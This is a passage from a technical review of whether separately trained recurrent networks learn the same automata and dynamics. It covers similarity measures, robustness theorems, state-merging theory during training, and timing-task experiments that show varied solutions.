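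They compared the networks at three levels. For behaviour, they made the sequences or delays twice as long as in training and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distances between all pairs of networks. For weights, they used the distance under the best reordering.

A DSA distance is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even two samples of activity from one network give slightly different matrices. Huang and colleagues split each network's recorded activity in two and compared the halves, which were about 0.012 apart for the 3-bit flip-flop. Across tasks, the distances between separately trained networks were about ten times their baselines on average. So the dynamics differed between seeds, even on tasks where other measures suggest a shared solution. This is compatible with the near-zero distances that Ostrow and colleagues reported,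 since a small difference can still be reliably larger than noise. Networks with different dynamics could also still have the same automaton. For example, two flip-flop networks that settle into their memory states at different speeds would have different matrices but the same automaton.

Huang and colleagues varied four factors:

| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer inputs |
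|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Network size | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Regularisation | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes the network's internal representation. In lazy learning, where this change is small, the network mostly reuses its initial random features, which differ from seed to seed. Regularisation here means a penalty that either pushes many weights to zero or limits the number of independent patterns in the recurrent weights.

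The result for network size depends on how the weights and learning rate are scaled. Larger networks tend to learn more lazily, so Huang and colleagues used a scaling that keeps feature learning roughly constant. Without it, the widest networks learned the 3-bit flip-flop more lazily and their dynamics became less alike. Simply training bigger networks may therefore make their dynamics either more or less alike.

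The last column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because networks with equal average errors can make different mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that SVCCA did not follow the same trends as DSA, so the claim that runs become more alike applies to their dynamics as measured by DSA, not to their activations in general.

### Why harder tasks pulled dynamics together and weights apart

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding channels, from 3 up to 32 for the flip-flop. They explain the dynamics with Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle: the more demands a task has, the fewer ways there are to meet them all at once.

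The 32-bit flip-flop task has $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, memory states. Even at the maximum training length, a network would process only about 980 million time steps, so it could never visit most of these states. It therefore can't learn each state separately and has to exploit the structure of the task, most obviously by treating each channel as its own two-state memory. With three channels there are only eight states, so a network visits each one many times during training and could succeed with a less orderly solution.

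The weights moved apart because harder tasks required more feature learning. Huang and colleagues confirmed that the weights moved further from their starting values as the number of channels grew. The direction of this movement depends on the random start, so moving further also separated the runs. The same cube of memory states can have many orientations in a space of 128 hidden units, and each orientation needs different weights. *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* (2020) shows four runs on the 3-bit task that all produced a similar cube, but rotated differently.

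Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the strength of feature learning while keeping the task the same. Stronger feature learning again made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike. However, it made errors on longer inputs less alike, perhaps because the networks fitted the training sequences too closely, whereas harder tasks had made these errors more alike. Feature learning therefore can't fully explain the effects of task complexity.

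The convergence in dynamics may also be smaller than it appears. The single-network baseline fell too as each of the four tasks got harder. For the flip-flop, it dropped from about 0.012 with three channels to about 0.0075 with 32. Part of the fall in distances between networks may therefore come from the measure. But lengthening the delay in the comparison task had the same effect on dynamics and weights as adding channels, so the number of channels alone is less likely to explain the result.

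### Agreement that comes from training

When runs agree, the reason may be the training method rather than the task. In Qian and Pehlevan's delayed-recall task, gradient descent from small initial weights found the simplest solution, a single pattern of activity that persists through the delay. The network can also solve the task in a very different way, by passing the remembered number along a chain of patterns and amplifying it just before the output is due. This solution uses less total activity but larger weights, and ordinary training doesn't find it.

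The same researchers had already shown that training can produce such alternatives. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) penalized a new network whenever a linear formula could predict its activity from that of ordinarily trained networks. The new networks still solved the tasks, but with different geometry and dynamics. Fifty ordinary runs that look alike therefore don't show that the task has only one solution. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found that even ordinary training sometimes produces qualitatively different dynamics.

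### Similar geometry and the same automaton

Similar geometry is neither necessary nor sufficient for two networks to share an automaton. Three hypothetical parity networks make this concrete. Each has two hidden units, and the first unit is always 0.9 for odd and −0.9 for even. They differ in the second unit:

| Network | Second unit is 0.9 when | Second unit is −0.9 when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the last symbol was 1 | the last symbol was 0 |
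| 2 | the state is "odd, last 1" or "even, last 0" | the state is "odd, last 0" or "even, last 1" |
| 3 | the count of 1s modulo 4 is 2 or 3 | the count of 1s modulo 4 is 0 or 1 |

Networks 1 and 2 have identical unreduced automata, with the same four states and transitions. Networks 1 and 3 implement the two four-state parity machines described earlier, which have different state partitions. Yet CCA gives both pairs the same score, an average correlation of 0.5, because on long random strings the first units correlate perfectly and the second units not at all.

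Suppose the second unit takes the values 0.1 and −0.1 instead. It accounts for only about 1% of the variance, so SVCCA discards it in the first step. All three networks get a perfect score of 1, although the third still counts modulo 4.

These three networks share a minimal automaton, but networks with highly similar activations may not. A network that implemented the faulty 200-state parity counter could match a correct network's geometry almost perfectly on every string of up to 100 symbols and yet recognize a different language. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, warns more generally that agreement on one set of inputs may just mean that those inputs were easy.

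Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically for two-layer linear networks. Networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function using different representations. They also found an exception: networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights have to use representations specific to the task. The networks they analysed mathematically are not recurrent, so it is an open question whether the exception carries over to automaton states.

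*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to contradict the point above only because the paper uses a much stricter definition, which counts two representations as similar only if they are equally useful for reconstructing the entire input. Networks 1 and 3 would fail that test, since one retains the last symbol and the other doesn't. The guarantee also concerns what someone could decode from the hidden states, not what the networks output. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point, drawing mostly on vision and language models, that similarity measures differ in strength and that one pair of networks can pass a weak test and fail a stronger one.

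## How training can lead different runs to the same automaton

A network that solves a finite-state task reliably despite noise must have a certain internal structure, whatever its random seed. That leaves open why training would lead a network to such a solution, and whether training makes runs alike in other ways. Researchers now have a fairly detailed theory of this for small networks.

### What robustness to noise requires

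Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. The theorem assumes that noise can move the hidden state by up to a small, fixed distance at every step, and that the network still always gives the right output. The space of hidden states must then contain a separate region for each state of the minimal automaton. Each region has some thickness, so it can't be a single point or a line.

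The regions also have to follow the automaton's transitions. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online text on neural networks and automata, gives the condition formally. Let $X_j$ be the region for state $q_j$, and suppose the automaton moves from $q_j$ to $q_i$ on the symbol σ. Then

$$f(X_j, \sigma) \subseteq X_i,$$

which means that every hidden state in the first region has to land in the second. For parity there are two regions, Even and Odd. A 0 sends each region into itself, and a 1 sends each into the other.

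The Myhill–Nerode argument requires the hidden states for odd and even strings to differ but allows them to be arbitrarily close together. If they were that close, an arbitrarily small disturbance could cause an error, as Tiňo and colleagues note. Casey's theorem adds that the regions are thick. This also partly answers Kolen's objection to extraction, because Casey proved that a sufficiently fine grid can always separate thick regions.

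Casey also proved that a loop in the automaton, such as the one from Odd to itself on 0, requires an attractor. An attractor is a set of hidden states that nearby hidden states approach as the network repeatedly reads the same symbol. Tiňo and colleagues found such attractors in networks with two or three recurrent units. Loops appeared as stable fixed points, and a cycle through five automaton states appeared as an orbit that repeated every five steps.

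The proof of the main theorem assumes that the language is regular. Casey also stated a corollary, that noisy networks of this kind can recognise only regular languages, but Maass and Orponen found an error in its proof, which they described in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. The proof assumed that a bounded space has room for only finitely many separate thick regions, but the interval from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many, such as 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6, and so on. Maass and Orponen proved the corollary differently, for much more general noise, and Casey later published a corrected proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998).

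The limit on the size of the noise is essential. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag studied Gaussian noise, which is usually small but can occasionally move the hidden state a long way. They proved that a network with such noise can recognise a language only if the last few symbols decide whether any long string belongs to it. This rules out parity, and even the set of strings that begin with 0. At each step, the noise makes any two input histories harder to tell apart by at least a fixed factor, so the network gradually loses information about everything except its most recent input. Casey's assumption of bounded noise is more realistic for networks on digital computers, where the main source of noise is rounding error.

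Casey's theorem doesn't determine where the regions lie, what shape they have or how many clusters each contains. The Odd region could hold one cluster, or two that differ in the last symbol read. The theorem therefore guarantees a shared minimal automaton but not a shared state partition. It also applies only to networks that already work on every string, and doesn't explain how training on short strings could produce such a network.

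### From a tree to a finite automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe studied how this happens by training a network with one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units on parity, using every string of up to ten symbols. They started from small random weights and ran ordinary gradient descent on the squared error for 1,000 passes, without regularisation. Nothing in this procedure explicitly rewarded a small automaton or good performance on longer strings.

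After every pass, they extracted an automaton directly from the hidden vectors. They set the merging distance ε to 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states.

At first the automaton had only a few states and random outputs, because the small weights gave many strings nearly identical hidden vectors. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. A tree like this fits the training data perfectly but provides no rule for longer strings. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state.

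The automaton was then finite, and the error on longer strings fell at all tested lengths at the same time. A finite transition table covers strings of any length, which explains the network's accuracy at 10,000 symbols.

The average distance between hidden states grew throughout training, so a general contraction can't explain the merging. A contraction would have merged states by bringing more of them within the fixed threshold.

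### Why nearby hidden states merge

Suppose two strings should receive the same output after every continuation, and the network already gives the correct outputs for one of them. Gradient descent can correct the outputs for the other by moving its hidden state towards that of the first, because nearby hidden states give similar outputs.

Van Rossem and Saxe modelled two nearby hidden states, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the $N$ continuations that follow both of the strings that produce them in the training data. They assumed that the network is flexible enough for gradient descent to freely change the two hidden states and how each continuation turns a hidden state into an output. The difference between the hidden states is $dh = h_2 - h_1$, and $dy_i$ is the resulting difference in output after continuation $i$. When $dh$ is small, $dy_i$ is roughly proportional to it.

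If the two strings have the same targets, gradient descent can remove the difference in outputs in two ways. It can bring the hidden states together, or it can make the outputs less sensitive to the difference between them. It does both at once, and the model's equations imply that the following quantity stays constant:

$$A = \lVert dh \rVert^2 - \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\, s, \qquad s = \left\langle \frac{\lVert dy_i \rVert^2}{\lVert dh \rVert^2} \right\rangle_i.$$

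Here $s$ is the sensitivity averaged over the continuations, and $1/\tau_h$ and $1/\tau_y$ are the effective learning rates of the hidden states and the output maps.

Since $A$ is constant, the two terms fall by equal amounts, and whichever starts smaller reaches zero first. If the squared distance starts at 0.04 and the sensitivity term at 0.09, the distance reaches zero first and the states merge. If the starting values are swapped, the sensitivity term reaches zero while the squared distance is still 0.05. The outputs now match, so gradient descent stops moving the states closer and they remain separate.

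If the targets differ after at least one continuation, the final squared distance is

$$\frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B}, \qquad B = \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\left\langle \lVert y^*_{2,i} - y^*_{1,i} \rVert^2 \right\rangle_i,$$

where $y^*_{1,i}$ and $y^*_{2,i}$ are the two targets after continuation $i$. Because $B$ is positive, so is the final distance, and the states never merge.

The remaining step is to estimate the starting values. With small initial weights, each step of the network brings hidden states closer together, by an average factor $G$ below 1. Strings that have gone through more steps therefore start with closer hidden states. This gives the merger condition:

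$$y^*_{1,i} = y^*_{2,i} \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{and} \qquad C < N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

- $N$ is the number of continuations that follow both strings in the training data.
- $G$ is the shrinking factor, which is smaller when the initial weights are smaller.
- $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two strings.
- $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. It is 0 here, because the network must also give an output immediately after each string.
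- $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

With $n = 0$, the right-hand side becomes $N/G^m$, so small initial weights, more data and longer strings all favour merging. More continuations help because each contributes a smaller share of the loss, so the sensitivity falls more slowly, while all of them together act on the same two hidden states.

The effect of string length is less straightforward, because longer strings have fewer continuations within the ten-symbol limit. Two strings of length 3 share 255 continuations, and two of length 4 share 127. If $G$ is 0.1, the right-hand side still rises about fivefold, from 255,000 to 1.27 million. If $G$ were above roughly a half, the right-hand side would fall with length. The prediction that longer strings merge more easily therefore holds only if the weights are quite small, and a $G$ below 1 is not enough.

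This model predicts that a pair with matching targets will move together from the start, so it doesn't explain why the automaton first grows into a tree. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore analysed a second version in which the two hidden states can move at different speeds. The hidden state of a longer string tends to move faster, because it depends on more applications of the same weights. The two states can therefore separate before they merge. In the trained network, pairs that differed more in length were indeed more likely to separate first.

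The model assumes that the two states are close, so this initial separation also raises a doubt about it. Van Rossem and Saxe checked how accurate the linear approximation was during training. For pairs that merged, the largest term it leaves out never exceeded a tenth of the term it keeps.

### How well the experiments support the theory

Van Rossem and Saxe found 103,460 merged pairs, and the two strings in every pair agreed on all possible future outputs. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because a network with zero training loss could hardly have merged a disagreeing pair, whatever the reason for merging. In the parity task, two strings that disagree on any future output disagree immediately, since one is odd and the other even. If their hidden states had merged, the network would have given both nearly the same output and got at least one wrong.

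The other predictions are a better test. Mergers began only when the shorter string in a pair reached a certain length, as the merger condition implies. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the initial weight scale and the amount of training data. Every run fitted its training data, but the runs fell into two groups with a sharp boundary between them. Those with smaller initial weights or more data learned a finite automaton and scored 100% on strings of 100 symbols. The others learned a complete tree and scored 50%, no better than guessing.

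The theory predicts that such a boundary exists but not where it lies, because $C$ is unknown. It also covers only two hidden states at a time. In a real network all hidden states depend on the same weights, so moving one pair affects others.

### Where redundant states come from

The merger condition explains part of the redundancy in the finished parity automaton, which van Rossem and Saxe reduced to two states with Hopcroft's minimisation algorithm. Short strings may never meet the condition, so their hidden states remain separate even when the task doesn't distinguish them. Many pairs of longer strings didn't merge either, perhaps because their hidden states never came close enough to interact. Strings of up to ten symbols form about 1.05 million pairs with equal parity. Even if all 103,460 mergers came from one network, about nine in ten of these pairs stayed separate.

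The network can generalise before merging is complete, as long as every transition leads to an existing state. The outputs are then already correct, so further merging would not reduce the training loss.

The architecture can add a different kind of redundancy. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* describes Elman networks with weights set by hand to implement a given automaton. Such a network forms a cluster for each combination of automaton state and input symbol, because its new hidden state depends on both. For parity, this gives four clusters, which record the parity and the last symbol read, as in the hypothetical network with clusters A to D.

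If the architecture favours recording the last symbol, many runs may share the resulting redundant states. But if redundant states remain because certain hidden states never came close to each other during training, they probably depend on the random initialization and differ from run to run.

### How long the training strings must be

Van Rossem and Saxe remark that the learned automaton is guaranteed to be equivalent to the task automaton if the training data contain every string no longer than the number of states in the task automaton. They reason that these strings reach all of its states. The remark is incorrect as stated, because the guarantee also depends on the number of states in the learned automaton.

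A three-state version of the faulty parity counter described earlier is a counterexample. It stops counting at 2, so it goes wrong only on strings with at least three 1s, such as 111. Parity needs two states, and a limit equal to that number would test strings of up to two symbols and miss the error. The limit of m + n − 2 gives the correct length, three symbols.

Using the learned automaton's size, m, instead would correct the remark for parity, because m + 2 − 2 = m. It would not be enough for tasks that need more than two states. It also wouldn't help choose the training data, because nobody knows the learned automaton's size before training.

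In the main parity experiment, the extracted automaton reduced to the parity machine, which proves that the two are equivalent. This proof doesn't require agreement on strings of up to ten symbols, which guarantees equivalence only if the learned automaton has at most ten states. Whether the network itself matches the extracted automaton on every string depends on how stable its merged states are.

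### Other tasks and architectures

Parity is an unusually simple task, so van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments on randomly generated automata with up to seven states. They also replaced the ReLU units with tanh units on the parity task. Both changes gave qualitatively similar results, including the tree and the later mergers. The pattern remained, though noisier, when they added a sudden jump to the output function, which breaks the model's assumption of continuity.

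However, two of these experiments used smaller initial weights, at a quarter of the original scale for the random automata and a tenth for the tanh network. Even the original scale was a tenth of the usual setting for this type of initialisation. These results show that merging isn't specific to parity or ReLU, but not that it happens under ordinary training settings.

The evidence for transformers is weaker. A transformer processes all positions together instead of carrying a hidden state from one symbol to the next, so merging two of its internal vectors doesn't create a loop as it does in an automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96. The number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the recurrent network, but the vectors in the hidden layer showed no clear merging. The number of attention patterns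 also depended heavily on the merging threshold. A much higher or lower threshold gave either a single state or the maximum number throughout training.

### Does merging make different seeds converge?

Van Rossem and Saxe reported how the number of states and the accuracy varied with the training settings. They did not compare automata from different seeds or report whether two automata with equal accuracy had the same states, so any conclusion about convergence between seeds is an inference.

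The inference is sound for minimal automata, since all runs that are correct on every string have the same minimal automaton. The theory adds an explanation of why training on short strings would produce a correct automaton, and why the initial weight scale and the amount of data matter so much.

The theory suggests that the full state partition will probably differ between runs. Runs with the same settings should start merging strings at about the same length, so they may have similar redundant states for short strings. But which longer strings merge depends on which hidden states happen to come close, and that depends on the initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe use this kind of reasoning, rather than a comparison of runs, to suggest that different animals may learn different versions of one algorithm.

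### Noise during training

Adding noise during training can also lead a network to form discrete states. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández did this, the activations moved towards −1 and 1, because tanh is steep near zero and almost flat at the extremes. If a unit's total input is close to 0, a disturbance of 0.1 changes its activation by about 0.1. If the input is close to 3, the same disturbance changes it by only about 0.001. Training therefore favours large inputs, which protect the output from noise.

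They also penalised large weights, which tends to push activations towards zero. To keep this penalty from working against the noise, they multiplied the noise in each unit by that unit's previous activation. The noise then had little effect on units with activations near −1, 0 or 1.

In a network with 20 units trained on Tomita's language 3, only four units remained active, and each was always close to −1 or 1. The network used only eight of the 16 possible combinations of these values, and these eight served as the states of an automaton. Minimisation reduced them to five and gave the correct automaton. Noise had made the states discrete but had not removed all the redundant ones.

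Oliva and Lago-Fernández also trained 20 networks for each task and tested them on strings of a million symbols, although the training strings had at most 100. The noisy networks made no errors in the results they presented. An ordinary LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on language 3, and much earlier on a task that required remembering the first symbol.

This success on the memory task is consistent with Maass and Sontag's proof that Gaussian noise eventually destroys such memories. Their proof concerns strings of unlimited length, and a unit far into the flat part of tanh could keep its sign for millions of steps despite the noise.

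The experiment is good evidence that noise leads repeated runs to the same behaviour, but much weaker evidence about their state partitions. Oliva and Lago-Fernández described the clusters of one example network for language 3. Other networks trained on the same language could have had a different number of clusters, or grouped the strings differently, and still reduced to the same five states.

### Changing the training objective

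The loss function can also affect whether a network becomes an exact finite-state machine. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) trained very small tanh networks to add binary numbers. At each step the network reads one bit from each number, starting with the least significant, and outputs one bit of the sum, so it only has to remember the carry.

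Researchers usually train such a network with cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct bit, the loss is −log $p$. This never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing $p$ towards 1 and the weights tend to grow. Anselmi argues that the resulting network is fragile, because small rounding errors can push its hidden state across a boundary. The alternative is a "repulsive dead-zone" loss:

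$$L(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p < 0.90, \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.90 \le p \le 0.98, \\ -\log(1 - p + 10^{-7}) & \text{if } p > 0.98. \end{cases}$$

When a prediction is between 0.90 and 0.98, the loss is zero, so training does not adjust the prediction. Above 0.98, the loss penalises the network for being too confident.

In training with two hidden units on all 256 sums of two four-bit numbers, the loss stayed low for thousands of passes, then suddenly fell to zero at pass 8,717. Anselmi tested the networks on every sum of numbers with up to 14 bits, on long random inputs, and on difficult special cases, and found no errors. Training on only the 16 sums of two-bit numbers also worked, but it took more than 300,000 passes and a modified optimisation method.

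Anselmi interprets the sudden fall as a phase transition, in which the continuous space of hidden states breaks up into discrete regions. Some of the suddenness, however, comes from the loss function. Predictions between 0.90 and 0.98 have zero loss, but the loss is about 0.105 just below that range and about 3.9 just above it. The total loss therefore drops abruptly to zero when the last prediction enters the range, even if the network's internal structure changes only slightly.

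The evidence for an exact machine is stronger. Anselmi took a trained two-unit network, adjusted its weights slightly by hand to simplify them, and proved that the result adds numbers of any length correctly. In this network, all information about earlier bits passes through a single number,

$$Z = -0.4h_1 - 0.25h_2.$$

$Z$ stays close to 0 when there is no carry and close to 0.25 when there is one. For example, if the network adds 1 and 1 with no previous carry, it outputs 0 and $Z$ rises to about 0.25. If the next two bits are both 0, it outputs 1 and $Z$ returns to near 0.

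The hidden states lie in four separate regions, one for each combination of carry and output bit. Every input sends each region into the interior of one of the four, leaving a margin for error. These are the thick regions that Casey's theorem requires, and they match the four states of the smallest machine whose states encode both the carry and the latest output.

Because of this margin, sufficiently small changes to the weights do not change the machine. Anselmi proved that the exact solutions include open regions of weight settings, not only isolated points. Different runs could therefore end with different weights and still implement the same machine.

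The proof shows that training with finite precision can reach one of these exact solutions, but not how often it will do so from a random start. An open region can be very small, and faulty machines can occupy open regions too. The proof therefore doesn't establish Anselmi's conclusion that a suitably optimised network will inevitably converge to an exact solution.

The argument against cross-entropy also conflicts with other evidence. Merrill and Tsilivis suggested that growing weights help a network become a finite automaton by pushing its activations to the extremes. Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained with cross-entropy, and their networks handled a million symbols with activations close to −1 and 1. Extreme activations therefore don't by themselves make a network fragile, at least when it has learned to withstand noise.

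## Runs that perform alike in training but learn different computations

Independently trained networks that give the same outputs on every training input can still compute different things. Much of the evidence comes from neuroscience tasks that involve timing or short-term memory, in which networks read signals that vary over time.

### Two neurons, three kinds of dynamics

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, began with a network of just two neurons and four adjustable weights. Its state $x$ changes continuously according to

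$$\dot{x} = -x + W\tanh(x).$$

The network starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time 10. The loss depends only on its distance from the target at that moment, so its path before and after doesn't matter. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 of these networks from random initial weights and found solutions with three kinds of dynamics:

- The network settles at a stable fixed point near the target.
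- It enters a limit cycle, a closed loop that passes near the target again and again.
- It passes through the target once and then decays to zero.

All three are in the right place at time 10, but their states differ afterwards.

Some solutions form a continuous band in weight space, while others lie in separate regions. The dynamics can change in kind even along the band, so a path of equally good solutions can connect two networks that behave differently after time 10.

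A simpler, linear version of the task shows how disconnected sets of solutions arise. Each step multiplies the state by $W$, and the network has to move the state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps. Rotating by 45° at each step works, and so does rotating by 225°, because two such turns total 450°, which is equivalent to 90°. After one step, the first network is at about (0.71, 0.71) and the second at (−0.71, −0.71), but the loss doesn't include that step. No continuous path of perfect solutions connects the two, so the initial weights can determine which one training finds.

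The activation function also affects which computation a network learns. When Turner and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, no network learned a limit cycle, but in some, the state grew without bound after passing the target.

### Three timing and memory tasks

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 simple recurrent networks on each of three tasks:

- **Interval reproduction.** The network receives a Ready pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a Set pulse. It has to produce a Go pulse after an equal interval.
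- **Interval discrimination.** Two pulses mark the ends of two consecutive intervals of 10 to 30 steps each. The network has to report which interval was longer.
- **Delayed discrimination.** The network receives two pulses of different strengths, separated by a delay of up to 24 steps, and has to report which was stronger.

Two of the networks that learned interval reproduction are both accurate on the training intervals, but their solutions differ. One uses separate regions of its state space for the intervals before and after the Set pulse. After the Ready pulse it follows an almost circular path, and if no Set pulse arrives, it settles into a limit cycle. The other network uses the same path for both intervals. The Ready pulse starts it along this path, which ends in a Go pulse, and the Set pulse moves it back to an earlier point. If the Set pulse comes too late, the network has already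 produced a Go pulse.

On a delayed discrimination task, one network stored the strength of the first pulse by keeping its state near a fixed point, a different one for each strength. Another stored it as a limit cycle. The delay varied, so the second pulse could arrive at any stage of the cycle, but the network still answered correctly. Its output began to oscillate only when Turner and colleagues tested stronger pulses and longer delays than those used in training.

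### Turning trajectories into a graph

To compare all 400 networks, Turner and colleagues reduced each one to a small directed graph, which they call its reduced dynamics. The method works as follows:

1. Run the network without input from a chosen starting state. Each state along the way becomes a node, labelled with the network's output.
2. Apply the task's input pulses at suitable points along this trajectory, and add an arrow for each pulse.
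3. Continue from each new state without input until the network repeats a cycle or almost stops moving.
4. Merge trajectories that converge.
5. Apply a list of rules that repeatedly simplify small groups of up to four nodes.

For step 4, they score how close two states are relative to how fast the network is moving:

$$\text{score}(h_1, h_2) = \frac{2\lVert h_1 - h_2\rVert}{q(h_1) + q(h_2)},$$

where $q(h)$ is the distance the network moves in one step from $h$. Two states 0.02 apart have a score of 0.2 if the network moves 0.1 per step, but a score of 2 if it moves only 0.01. A low score suggests that the two trajectories have converged.

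The graph looks like an automaton, but a DFA for interval reproduction would need many states to count the steps that have passed. The graph compresses these states into a few nodes and discards the durations, so networks that wait for different lengths of time can have the same graph.

An arrow from a node back to itself also means something different here than in a DFA, where such an arrow for the Set pulse would mean that the pulse changes nothing. The graph of the network that uses one path for both intervals has this arrow, but the node represents a whole stretch of the path. The Set pulse moves the network back along that stretch and so changes the timing of the Go pulse.

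The graphs also cover only inputs that fit the task. For interval reproduction, Turner and colleagues gave one Ready pulse and one Set pulse per trial, so the graph doesn't show how a network responds to two Ready pulses in a row. Matching graphs are therefore weak evidence that two networks are equivalent, but different graphs are better evidence that they differ, particularly when the networks also give different outputs on longer intervals.

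### A handful of types

The 400 networks trained on each task produced only a few common types of graph:

| Task | Number of common types | Share of networks they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | 4 | 93% |
| Interval discrimination | 4 | 88% |
| Delayed discrimination | 8 | 69% |

The networks therefore learned more than one computation, though some networks shared the same one. Delayed discrimination produced more types partly because that task has more kinds of input, which limits how far the method can simplify the graphs.

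Turner and colleagues describe the networks as having identical hyperparameters, but the 400 networks had 20, 30, 40 or 50 units, so some of the variation may come from size rather than the random start. Size can't explain all of it, though. In each task, some networks don't belong to any of the common types, so there must be at least five types. Since there were only four sizes, some networks of the same size must have learned different types. The two-neuron networks also varied, although they were all the same size.

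Architecture affected how common each type was. Turner and colleagues also trained GRUs and LSTMs on interval reproduction, and some types appeared in all three architectures. But the most common type among the GRUs appeared in none of the 400 simple networks. Someone who compared one GRU with one simple network could therefore conclude, depending on the seeds, either that architecture makes no difference or that it determines the solution.

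### Does output at every step leave less freedom?

These results seem to contradict those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who found very similar layouts of fixed points across architectures. Turner and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they used other tasks and because they tested their networks on unexpected inputs. The choice of task seems to matter more. When they gave unexpected inputs to networks trained on one of the earlier tasks, in which the network adds up one of two noisy signals, the networks' errors differed in size but not in kind.

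They conjecture that the earlier tasks leave less freedom in how a network stores information because those tasks require an informative output at every step. In the flip-flop task, for example, the output always shows what the network should be remembering. In the three timing and memory tasks, the output stays at zero until near the end of the trial, so until then it doesn't constrain how the network stores information.

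The linear two-step example shows how this could work. If the loss also required the network to be at (0.71, 0.71) after the first step, the 45° rotation would be the only solution, because the two requirements together determine all four weights. The idea also fits Huang and colleagues' finding that more demanding tasks made networks' dynamics more alike. However, requiring output at every step cannot rule out redundant states, since a network that reports parity after every symbol can still count 1s modulo 4.

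Qian and Pehlevan's 2025 experiments suggest that the conjecture is at best incomplete. They trained 40 ordinary networks per task, with ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. In one task, the network receives an angle, stores it through a delay, and outputs it only at the end, when a cue disappears. The ordinary networks all stored the angle in the same way, as a position on a ring of fixed points, so late output doesn't always lead to varied solutions. Solutions to timing tasks may vary more because those tasks need activity that keeps changing.

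Networks penalised for resembling ordinary ones also found new solutions to tasks that do require informative output at every step. The penalty increased with how accurately a linear formula could reconstruct an ordinary network's activity from the penalised network's activity. Penalising only the reverse reconstruction would have let a network keep the ordinary solution and reduce its penalty by adding large amounts of irrelevant activity. The comparison excluded the activity that drives the output, because any accurate network has to share it.

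On the flip-flop task, the first penalised network had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memory states and relied on oscillations instead. The second had a fixed point for each state, but none was stable. The task therefore allows solutions that did not appear in any of the 40 ordinary training runs. Turner and colleagues' conjecture may describe what gradient descent tends to produce rather than what a task permits.

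The alternatives' flip-flop outputs had small but visible errors, and ordinary networks usually did better in conditions like those in training. But the second alternative did better on the flip-flop task when noise was high, and the first did better at remembering angles when both the noise and the memory demands were high, which suggests that the alternatives aren't just worse approximations. The comparisons include only one network of each alternative kind per task, so they show that other solutions exist but give little evidence of how reliably those solutions have these advantages. Qian and Pehlevan did not extract automata, so the alternatives may still implement the same automaton as the ordinary networks.

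### Different mechanisms, possibly the same automaton

Runs can also differ when the loss depends on the output throughout a trial. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms, from 4–7 Hz up to 30–50 Hz. A brief pulse selects the rhythm, and the network must sustain it until the next pulse. The output is the average activity of all 100 units. The loss depends only on how much of the output's power falls in the right frequency range, so it permits many different waveforms.

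The networks switched rhythms by changing which units oscillated strongly, by shifting the average activity of the whole network so that it oscillated at a different frequency, or by changing the units' relative timing. In the last case, the units kept oscillating at the old frequency, but their peaks and troughs cancelled out in the average.

The mechanism varied between runs. When switching from the 8–13 Hz rhythm to the 14–29 Hz one, 13 networks used cancellation and 7 suppressed the old oscillation in the individual units. In one network that used cancellation, the old oscillation nearly doubled in strength in the average unit but disappeared from the output.

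However, all 20 networks may implement the same finite-state machine. The task needs one state for each rhythm, and each pulse moves the network to the state for its rhythm. Cancellation and suppression are different ways of producing the output in a state, and both can use the same transitions. Yamaguti and Nakamura compared the networks' activity rather than their responses to unusual inputs, so their results are good evidence that the mechanisms differ, but not that the automata do.

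### Training settings and what happens after the trial

In other experiments, networks produce the same outputs during a trial but behave differently after it ends. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained networks to output 0 during a delay and then 1 during a short response window. Some learned a line of slow points, along which the state moves slowly until the output switches on. Others learned a limit cycle. After the trial, the slow-point networks settled into constant activity, while the limit-cycle networks kept repeating the whole sequence.

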